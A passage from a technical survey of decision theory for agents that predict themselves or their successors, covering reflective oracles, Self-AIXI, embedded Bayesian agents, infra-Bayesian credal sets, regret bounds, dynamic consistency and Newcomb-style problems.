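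This covers a successor that is stronger than its parent only because it thinks for longer, since running time does not matter in M. But the parent can then query O for the probability of each of the successor's actions, so it never has to trust a successor whose choices it cannot foresee. A successor with an oracle strong enough to determine which programs halt could compute the answers of a limit-computable O and act against them, which would put it outside M.

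### Accurate forecasts and poor actions

The grain of truth lets an agent accurately predict what will happen under the policy it follows, but this does not ensure that the policy is good. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a round if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Yet the players' original policies are both Bayes-optimal under some priors over M, because each player is almost certain that any deviation would bring zero reward for ever.

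The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then picks again. This randomness makes it explore. Leike and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable agents of this kind for which, in every computable multi-agent environment, the probability that an agent's policy is within any given positive margin of the best response tends to 1. However, this result only concerns how well the agent does from the situation it has reached. An agent stuck in a trap, where no action makes any difference, would count as optimal, even though its regret from the start could be large.

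Kalai and Lehrer's original question concerned Bayes-optimal players who know the game but not each other's strategies, so the theorem about Thompson sampling does not settle it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution. They construct a mixture of all the strategies computable with the oracle and show that the mixture is itself computable with the oracle. Players who use this mixture as their model of each opponent eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, and the strategies are limit-computable for a suitable choice of oracle.

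John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of strategies can meet a list of plausible conditions, and many took this to mean that the problem had no general solution. One of his conditions is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives substantial probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the class must in some round take an action that this one never takes in that round.

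All of these results require the players to share one reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for independent agents. They consider it more sensible for a single agent that uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment. The assumption is arguably also easier to justify for a parent and its successor, because the parent could design the successor to use the same oracle.

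### Learning to predict one's own actions

AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures, assuming that it will act optimally at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces this search with learning. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments, and treats its past actions as evidence about which policy it is following. It then takes the action that would be best if its later actions followed the policy mixture.

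Suppose the agent knows that one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and its self-model initially predicts that it will pull each arm half the time. The agent therefore expects an average reward of 0.7 in later rounds whatever it does now, so it maximizes its current reward by pulling the better arm. After several such rounds, the self-model predicts that the agent will usually pull the better arm, and the expected average approaches 0.9. The agent makes a small improvement at each step and learns to expect similar improvements later.

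Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall relative to AIXI tends to zero in every environment in its class, as judged by its beliefs about the environment. One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's self-model includes its own policy. Catt and colleagues do not construct a class of policies for which this holds. They suggest adding the policy to the class, but that can change the policy, as in the loop described above. Wyeth and colleagues close this gap by proving that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle contains a version of Self-AIXI.

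The other assumption limits how much damage a single bad action can do. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action may exceed the shortfall after the agent's actual next action only by a factor smaller than 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, the first shortfall can be only about one per cent larger than the second, which seems very strict. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

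Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can be useful in practice, but the full agent is not computable, and the experiments do not test whether the theorem's assumptions hold. The self-model can follow improvements the agent makes by learning if its policy class covers them, but it gives the agent no special ability to predict a successor with more computing power.

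### Agents that are part of their own hypotheses

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing from its own actions about another machine running the same program. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation in their embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and observations together, and the agent updates on both.

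An agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent gives equal weight to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Cooperating would be conclusive evidence for the first universe, and defecting for the second, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it treated its copy's choice as independent of its own, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. The same reasoning would apply to a successor that shares much of its parent's design, since the parent's behaviour would be evidence about the successor's.

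An agent can make these forecasts only if it is somewhat uncertain about its own actions. If it is certain that it will pull the left arm, the probability of an observation given that it pulls the right arm is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to assign positive probability to every possible history. The mixture meets this requirement if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

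Their main theorem again assumes a grain of truth. Under that assumption, the agents' forecasts become accurate, and each agent's policy becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe. Solomonoff induction predicts with a prior that covers all computable hypotheses and favours short programs. An agent that uses it violates the assumption, because the agent is again too complex to belong to its own hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the assumption by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, whose hypotheses can include programs that use the inductor itself. Both approaches let an agent model others that rely on the same idealised predictor, but neither covers a successor with a stronger one.

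### Finite computing resources

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, has argued that reflective Solomonoff induction relies on an unrealistic model of computation and does not carry over to finite resources, however large. An agent that runs every 20-bit hypothesis for 1,000 steps uses about a billion steps in total, so to model itself it needs some way for a thousand-step program to reason about a billion-step one. A reflective oracle lets the short program query the long one's output probabilities. The oracle's limit-computability does not help, because an agent that has to act by a deadline cannot know whether its current approximation is any good.

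Kosoy's earlier work on optimal predictors assumes limited computing resources. An optimal predictor is an algorithm with a restricted running time whose average squared error on a family of questions is at most negligibly higher than that of any other algorithm under the same restriction. The questions may concern computations far too long for the predictor to run, including those of a stronger successor. Suppose the successor outputs 1 in 70 per cent of cases, and no fast algorithm can tell which cases. The optimal prediction is then 0.7 every time, with an average squared error of 0.21.

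Kosoy proposed that optimal predictors could do for bounded agents what reflective oracles do for unbounded ones, even when the questions are about agents that use such predictors themselves. Of the Bayesian replies, this one comes closest to covering a stronger successor, but its guarantee is only relative to other fast algorithms. The 0.7 in the example is the best available forecast, but the parent can't use it to determine which actions the successor will get right. The definition also covers only how to judge predictions, not how an agent should act on them. Kosoy's later incomplete hypotheses let the agent leave the successor's unpredictable choices open and rely only on the regularities it can learn.

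## Learning with incomplete hypotheses

A parent may be unable to predict which questions its successor will answer correctly, yet know that each answer has at least a 70 per cent chance of being right. A Bayesian parent must choose a single probability distribution over the successor's answers, although it has no reason to prefer one distribution that fits this knowledge over another. A quasi-Bayesian parent keeps every distribution that fits and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across them.

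### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. If there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

The maximin rule values each action by its lowest expected reward over the credal set K, and picks the action with the highest value:

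value of action a = the lowest E[r(a)] under any distribution in K

Requiring K to be convex does not affect the choice. A mixture's expected reward lies between those of the distributions in the mixture, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduces the rule through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people value a bet that pays $100 on the second urn less than the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, so the two bets on either urn must be worth $100 in total. But if the second urn's credal set contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, then under the rule each bet on that urn is worth $40, while each bet on the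 first is worth $50. The example shows that people often reason this way, but not that they are right to do so.

Randomising can improve a guarantee. Someone who has to bet on the second urn is guaranteed an expected $40 whether they choose red or black. If they toss a fair coin to choose the colour, they win with probability one half whatever the urn contains. This raises the guarantee to $50, although a Bayesian never expects to gain from such a toss.

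### Incomplete hypotheses and Murphy

An incomplete hypothesis assigns a credal set over the next observation to each history that ends in an action. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution. To find the best policy under an incomplete hypothesis, the agent imagines a zero-sum game against an opponent, Murphy, who chooses a distribution from the credal set in every round, always to the agent's disadvantage. Murphy represents the agent's caution about what the hypothesis leaves open, and the theory does not assume that the real world is hostile.

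In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define an incomplete hypothesis as true if, after every history and for every action, the distribution of the next observation belongs to the credal set that the hypothesis assigns to that action. Within these limits, the environment can follow a fixed pattern, change over time or react to the agent's earlier actions.

Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if an arm's average reward is always at least 0.6, the hypothesis that it is always at least 0.5 is also true. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but it usually guarantees very little. Realizability becomes a much weaker assumption, because the agent only needs a true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful. Such a hypothesis can leave most of the behavior of the agent's successor unspecified.

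### Guessing bits

In a version of an example Kosoy gave on AXRP, the agent guesses the next bit of an infinite sequence each round and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under hypothesis E, every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program can compute.

In even rounds, the agent guesses 0 and gets a reward of 1. In odd rounds, what it can guarantee depends on whether Murphy can foresee the guess. If the agent tosses a fair coin that Murphy cannot see, it is right with probability 1/2 whatever Murphy does. It cannot guarantee more, because Murphy can also choose the bit with a fair coin. The average reward in odd rounds is then 1/2, so the long-run average over all rounds is 3/4.

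If Murphy can foresee the guess, the agent gets no reward in the odd rounds and its average reward is 1/2. This lower figure applies when something in the environment can read both the agent's program and its random numbers, as a successor on the same machine might.

A Bayesian agent can do worse than either figure, even if one of its hypotheses is right about the even bits. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses:

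- P: even bits are always 0, and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9.
- Q: each even bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9.

In fact the even bits are always 0, and the odd bits repeat 1, 1, 1, 0. Over each cycle of eight bits, P gives the observations a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009, and Q gives them 0.4⁴ × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.0019. The odds in favour of Q roughly double with every cycle, so the agent soon relies on Q and always guesses 1. It is then wrong in every even round and right in three odd rounds out of four, for an average of 3/8.

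P loses because the agent has to judge its good predictions of the even bits together with its bad predictions of the odd bits. Adding a third hypothesis, which says that even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1 three quarters of the time, would solve the problem here, but only because it also describes the odd bits well. Hypothesis E makes no prediction about the odd bits, so they cannot count against it.

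### Regret against the maximin value

Let V(H) be the maximin value of an incomplete hypothesis H, meaning the highest expected utility that any policy can guarantee if H is true. The quasi-Bayesian regret of a policy π is

Rg(π, H) = V(H) − [the lowest EU(π, μ) of any environment μ that satisfies H]

If H contains a single environment, this is the ordinary regret. Learnability is defined as before, with this regret in place of the ordinary one. If an agent learns a class that contains H, its expected utility in any environment that satisfies H is at least V(H) in the limit as γ approaches 1. It may be higher, because the real environment need not be as bad as the one Murphy would choose.

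The guarantee holds for every true hypothesis, so the true hypothesis with the highest maximin value gives the strongest guarantee. Suppose the class contains E and also a hypothesis under which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1. If both are true, the agent's average must approach 1. If only E is true, it must approach at least 3/4 (with a hidden coin). If even bits are occasionally 1, E is false, but a looser hypothesis may still be true. For example, the hypothesis that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.9 gives a guarantee of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.

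A quasi-Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis H a prior weight w(H) and chooses the policy that maximises the weighted sum of its worst-case utilities:

the sum over all H of w(H) × [the lowest EU(π, μ) of any μ that satisfies H]

The agent is thus Bayesian between hypotheses and pessimistic within each one. If a countable class is learnable and every member has positive weight, quasi-Bayesian policies learn it, by the same argument as for Bayes-optimal policies. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret for every H, so its weighted average regret also vanishes. Quasi-Bayesian policies minimise this average, so theirs vanishes as well. Since regret is never negative, their regret for a particular H is at most the average divided by w(H). For instance, if the average is 0.0001 and the weight is 0.01, the regret for H is at most 0.01.

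This argument covers an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. An agent that decides one round at a time also needs a special update rule to keep to that policy.

### Bandits with credal sets

The definitions alone do not show which classes are learnable, or how fast. In 2021, Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that she and her collaborators had derived regret bounds only for some toy settings. Her 2024 thesis proves bounds for a much broader class of problems, a version of the stochastic linear bandit in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. The bounds are on total undiscounted regret over N rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero if the total grows more slowly than N.

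In one of the thesis's examples, the agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. The number of people who leave a residential area has a constant but unknown average. How they divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The agent can learn this average, while Murphy controls the split. An ordinary stochastic bandit would require a fixed distribution over both the total and the split. The usual adversarial linear bandit allows arbitrary changes from day to day, but requires each day's reward to depend linearly on the agent's choice.

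The main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
2. The restriction consists of linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average 0.8".
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
4. A finite list of unknown numbers, confined to a closed and bounded set, determines the equations, which are linear in those numbers.

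The algorithm starts with every hypothesis in the class. It selects the one with the highest maximin value and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough. It then discards the hypotheses that fit this average poorly and repeats the process. If the outcomes fit the selected hypothesis, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value, which is no lower than that of the true hypothesis.

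Kosoy proves that the expected regret grows as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √N is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The full bound also has a coefficient of

D² × W^(5/6) × R/S

where D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the number of independent equations. S measures the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the possible outcomes, and R resembles a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. The number of arms does not appear, because the algorithm only ever plays arms that are optimal under some hypothesis.

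If there is a positive gap between hypotheses, regret grows only as ln N. A positive gap means, roughly, that whenever confusing two hypotheses would reduce the agent's reward, their predictions for the arm the agent would play differ by at least some fixed distance. The gap appears in the denominator of the bound, so a small gap can make the bound too large to be useful for realistic N.

The thesis also proves lower bounds on regret for any algorithm, which show that some dependence on R and S is unavoidable. Regret depends heavily on the second assumption too. If inequalities replace the equations in a certain family of problems with d-dimensional outcomes, regret grows at least as fast as N^((d−3)/(d−1)). The exponent is 0.5 for d = 5 and 0.8 for d = 11, and it approaches 1 as d increases.

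This restriction matters because "the successor is right at least 70 per cent of the time" is an inequality. However, Kosoy points out that adversarial bandit algorithms can already handle a small number of arms. Suppose the parent can either use its successor's answer or work out its own, which is right with probability at least 0.6. An adversarial algorithm does nearly as well as the better of these two fixed choices, with regret of order √N over N rounds. If the hypothesis about the successor is true, the parent's long-run average reward is at least 0.7. If it is false, the average is still at least 0.6, as long as the parent loses only that round's reward when it gets an answer wrong.

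### Bounds for more general decisions

Appel and Kosoy allow any convex credal sets and ask which classes an agent can learn. Their theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how well an agent can earn reward and gather information at the same time. The agent has a current estimate of how the environment responds to its actions. For each hypothesis M, one version of the coefficient considers the quantity

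[M's maximin value] − [expected reward under the estimate] − c × [squared distance from the estimate to M]

where c sets how much reward the agent will give up for information. The distance is zero if the estimate lies inside M's credal sets. The agent chooses its action at random, with probabilities that make the largest of these quantities as small as possible. For every M, it then either earns close to M's maximin value or has a good chance of finding out that the estimate and M disagree.

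The estimates come from a simulated prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market whenever the market's prediction falls outside that hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant. The estimates can't remain bad, because a bettor with a true hypothesis would reliably profit from them and eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible.

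Another bettor bets that the market overestimates rewards. Without this bettor, the market could predict 0.9 for an arm that actually yields 0.8 without contradicting a true hypothesis that only requires at least 0.7. For a finite class, the bound on the estimation error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so going from a thousand hypotheses to a million adds only about 7 to the bound.

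Appel and Kosoy prove that an algorithm can keep total regret to a power of T, the number of rounds, with an exponent below 1, if the coefficient shrinks fast enough and the estimation error grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can do this. For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, they reduce the factor D² to D, which matches the classical theory.

They also cover robust Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a credal set over rewards and next states. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, and the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound is

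H × √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound is better for large T, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With rewards scaled the same way and constants ignored, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 100 million episodes for ten states and ten actions. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

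Both bounds compare the agent with the maximin value. The usual standard in adversarial problems is the best policy in hindsight, but earlier work found robust decision processes in which regret against that policy grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The maximin value avoids this because it is a weaker standard.

### An implementation and the cost of pessimism

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, presented in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no persistent state. As a check, they gave it ordinary hypotheses in four two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

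In their next test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change in every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, its expected reward is 0.3 per round below that of the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can fall 0.5 below. The Bayesian agents that do worse are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the test shows only that a poorly chosen prior can lead to worse results.

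In another test, the agent played Newcomb's problem, a game against a predictor, and chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it knew the rules in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The last test is more informative. The agent chooses between two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes pays −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in one credal set, while each Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value.

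| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the heavy losses of the agent with the wrong prior, but does no better than the agent with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm at a loss of 0.4 each, so the agent almost never pulls the better arm because it is guarding against the risky world.

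Much of this loss comes from putting both worlds in one credal set, which lets Murphy choose the risky one every time, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems for the common objection that maximin is too pessimistic. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis in the prior, a learning agent's average reward in a safe world would have to approach 0.7 over a long enough horizon. But the agent would need more time than these runs allowed. If the better arm brings a catastrophe once in 100 pulls, as the reported regrets suggest, an agent in a risky world still has a 37 per cent chance of pulling it 100 times without one.

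The same applies to the arms with changing probabilities. An agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of intervals would ignore the first arm even after it had yielded 0.7 on average for a million rounds. If the agent also had the hypothesis that this arm always yields at least 0.7, it would learn to use the arm. A quasi-Bayesian agent's pessimism therefore depends on which hypotheses its prior contains. If the world has a helpful regularity that no hypothesis captures, the theory doesn't require the agent to benefit from it.

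### Generality

Maximin also lacks a foundation like that of expected utility theory, which derives its rule from axioms about rational preference. In 2019, Kosoy said she did not know whether such a defence was possible. Her own argument was that maximin leads to reasonable guarantees for learning agents and can express almost any other long-run standard. She considered requirements of the form

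EU(π, μ) ≥ f(μ) in the limit, for every environment μ

where f sets the expected utility that the agent must reach in each environment. For an ordinary credal set, f is the maximin value inside the set and zero outside it. If f(μ) is the utility of some fixed policy in μ, the agent has to do at least as well as that policy everywhere. If f(μ) is the best possible utility in μ minus an allowance, the requirement limits ordinary regret. Kosoy sketched how her fuzzy beliefs can represent all of these.

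So maximin does not have to be pessimistic, but a framework that can express every standard gives no reason to choose one over another. Kosoy conceded that this generality could count as a drawback, because a more general framework contains less information and imposes fewer useful constraints. She answered that quasi-Bayesian learning provides the language for stating what one wants from an agent, and that the substance would come from theorems about which classes are learnable and how much data and computation learning them requires.

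The later bounds partly justify this answer. The lower bound for inequalities, for example, rules out fast learning for classes that are easy to define. But neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper deals with how much computation is needed, which matters a great deal to an agent that may be rewriting itself to compute faster.

### What low regret still permits

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees one could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though it considers it plausible that the theory brings the problem of unrealizable environments closer to a solution. The thesis and the 2025 paper came later and give learning rates for particular classes, but the criticism also concerns how much a guarantee requires of the agent.

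Incomplete hypotheses can rule out the earlier policy that has low regret in every bandit but plays the worse of two actions for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose the better action earns a reward of 1, the worse earns 0, and the class includes the hypothesis that allows every environment. This hypothesis has a maximin value of 1, because the better action earns 1 whatever the agent observes. An agent with low regret for this hypothesis must therefore play the better action almost all the time in every environment.

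A small change to the rewards weakens the guarantee. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 0.5 and a good observation adds another 0.5. Under the hypothesis that allows everything, Murphy never provides a good observation, so the maximin value is only 0.5. If every observation is in fact good, an agent that always plays the worse action receives 0.5 per round and meets its guarantee, although it could have received 1. To rule this out, the class needs another hypothesis, under which the observations are good whatever the agent does. An agent that relies on a successor likewise needs hypotheses about the specific ways the successor is useful, since a guarantee that holds for any successor may be very weak.

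## Whether the agent would want to replace its own rule

An agent that revises its beliefs after an observation and then chooses again may prefer an action that its original plan ruled out. If the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the observation, so its rule fails the replacement test.

A rule for revising beliefs is dynamically consistent if a plan that was best in advance is still best when the time comes to carry it out. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent way to update probabilities for an agent that maximises expected utility. For an agent with a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can lead the agent to abandon a plan that was best in advance.

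### A bet that reverses

Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn based on one of Daniel Ellsberg's. With the colours renamed, it holds 120 balls, of which 40 are red and the other 80 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ball drawn at random is red with probability 1/3, black with probability b and yellow with probability 2/3 − b, where b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent chooses between two bets that pay 1 if they win:

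- "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, which is 1/3 at worst.
- "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, whatever b is.

Maximin picks "black or yellow". Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so only the other case matters. Conditioning each distribution on "not yellow" gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and black a probability of b/(1/3 + b). The lowest value for red is 1/3, at b = 2/3, and the lowest value for black is 0, at b = 0, so the agent now prefers red.

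The earlier agent can foresee this. If it does nothing, it will end up with "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3. Binding its later self to black would guarantee 2/3, so it would pay any fee below 1/3 for that change to its program. Letting the agent toss a hidden coin reduces this incentive but does not remove it. After the news, the agent would choose red or black with equal probability, which guarantees 1/2 whether judged before or after the news, so binding is still worth up to 1/6.

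*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains such reversals as a change in the game. Before the news, Murphy must choose a single b, which determines both how often the ball is yellow and how the remaining balls divide. Setting b to 0 hurts a bet on black, but it also makes yellow, a winning color, as common as possible. An agent that conditions each distribution separately acts as if Murphy could choose b again after the news, when yellow no longer matters.

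Changing the credal set can restore consistency. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) cites a theorem by Epstein and Schneider that conditioning each distribution is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular. A rectangular set pairs every possible probability of the news with every possible distribution after it. In the urn example, the probability of "not yellow" is between 1/3 and 1, and so is the probability of red after that news. A rectangular set must therefore include the pair 1/3 and 1/3, which gives red an overall probability of 1/9, and the pair 1 and 1, which gives red a probability of 1. With this larger set, the agent prefers red from the start, so its preference doesn't reverse, but the set no longer reflects the one fact the agent knew, that a third of the balls are red.

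A single incomplete hypothesis of the kind described earlier is rectangular, because Murphy chooses from a new credal set after every history. A prior over several such hypotheses usually is not rectangular, because Murphy's choices within one hypothesis affect how strongly an observation supports that hypothesis against the others. A learning agent therefore cannot avoid the problem.

### Keeping the value of the other branches

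Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian update, published in 2020, keeps two things for each distribution in the set:

1. the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1;
2. the expected utility from the outcomes that did not occur, given what the agent would have done there.

The value of an action is the lowest total of the two parts over the whole set. In the urn, after "not yellow", the distribution with black share b keeps a weight of 1/3 for red, a weight of b for black and a value of 2/3 − b for the yellow balls. The two bets are then worth

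red: the lowest value of 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1/3

black: the lowest value of b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

These are the same values as before the news, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to bind itself.

The agent needs both parts. The unscaled probabilities show how well each distribution predicted the news. If one distribution gave the news a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the first keeps fifty times as much weight. But if the agent kept only these weights, the second distribution would tend to look like the worst case simply because its numbers are small. In the urn example, the weights alone would give 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the reversal would return.

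Kosoy and Appel prove that the update is dynamically consistent in general. In their proof, the two parts add up to the expected utility of the complete plan under the original distribution, so the agent ranks its options as it did at the start. The update then shifts and rescales all the values to a standard range, which does not affect the ranking.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice now depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. If yellow pays nothing under either bet, the kept value is 0, and the agent chooses red after "not yellow", just as it would have beforehand. Given the same news about the same urn, the agent therefore chooses black in one problem and red in the other. This violates the principle that Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) call "consequentialism" in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*. They note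 that an agent averse to unknown probabilities must in general give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. In their urn experiment, most subjects without this aversion satisfied both principles, and most subjects with it violated at least one.

Hanany and Klibanoff's own update rules also depend on the choice problem. They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set and discard the rest. A variant of their example shows that one compromise, such as giving red and black a probability of 1/2 each after the news, cannot always serve both problems. The variant adds a third bet that pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. The original choices are still best in advance. But after the news, the agent must give red a probability of at least 0.6 to keep to red in one problem and give black at least 0.6 to keep to black in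 the other, and no distribution does both.

### Predictors that read the agent's program

An agent may also want to replace its rule because something in its environment can predict its actions. An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has done, but Omega, the predictor in counterfactual mugging, also responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

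In 2019, Kosoy proposed replacing Omega's prediction with a guess by Murphy that the agent cannot see. If the agent contradicts the guess, it receives an infinite or at least very large reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. Murphy therefore avoids any guess that the agent is likely to contradict, and the maximin agent chooses as if its action determined the prediction.

Kosoy's example is a repeated counterfactual mugging. In each round, Murphy guesses whether the agent would pay, and a fair coin decides whether the agent faces a request for payment. If there is no request, the agent gets 1 if Murphy guessed "pay" and 0 if he guessed "refuse". If there is a request, paying costs 0.1 and refusing costs nothing, but a wrong guess adds 2. The average rewards per round are:

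| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

For example, 0.45 is ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.1. Paying guarantees 0.45 and refusing guarantees 0, so the agent pays.

A Nirvana reward of 2 is large enough here because the coin tests the guess in half the rounds. If requests came in only one round out of 100, Murphy could hold a paying agent's average to 0.019 by guessing "refuse". The reward would have to be about 99 to deter him.

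Nirvana does not work if the agent updates by ordinary conditioning. After a request, paying is then worth −0.1 at worst and refusing is worth 0 at worst, so the agent refuses. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the value of the branch with no request, which adds 0.5 if Murphy guessed "pay" and 0 if he guessed "refuse". With the request weighted by ½, paying is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 at worst and refusing is worth 0, as in the table.

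A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that an agent using Nirvana is just an evidential decision theorist that assigns zero probability to predictions being wrong. An evidential decision theorist chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. According to the reply, the objection holds for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Both agents take only the closed box. In counterfactual mugging, however, the evidential agent refuses to pay because it sees no benefit in paying once the request has arrived.

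The two also differ in a blackmail problem. An agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent demands $1,000, but sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Always paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for always refusing, because an agent that pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites. Brittany Gelb shows in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

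### Predictions that are never tested

Kosoy told AXRP that her framework solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar cases. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem shows that this claim needs a qualification. In that version, Omega puts $1 million in the first box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the second box after seeing the first one full. The best policy is to take only the full box, which earns $1 million.

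Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the first one full. The first box is then empty, so the agent can never contradict his guess, and Nirvana does not deter him. Whatever its policy, the agent expects an empty first box and a guarantee of at most $1,000, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would have earned $1 million.

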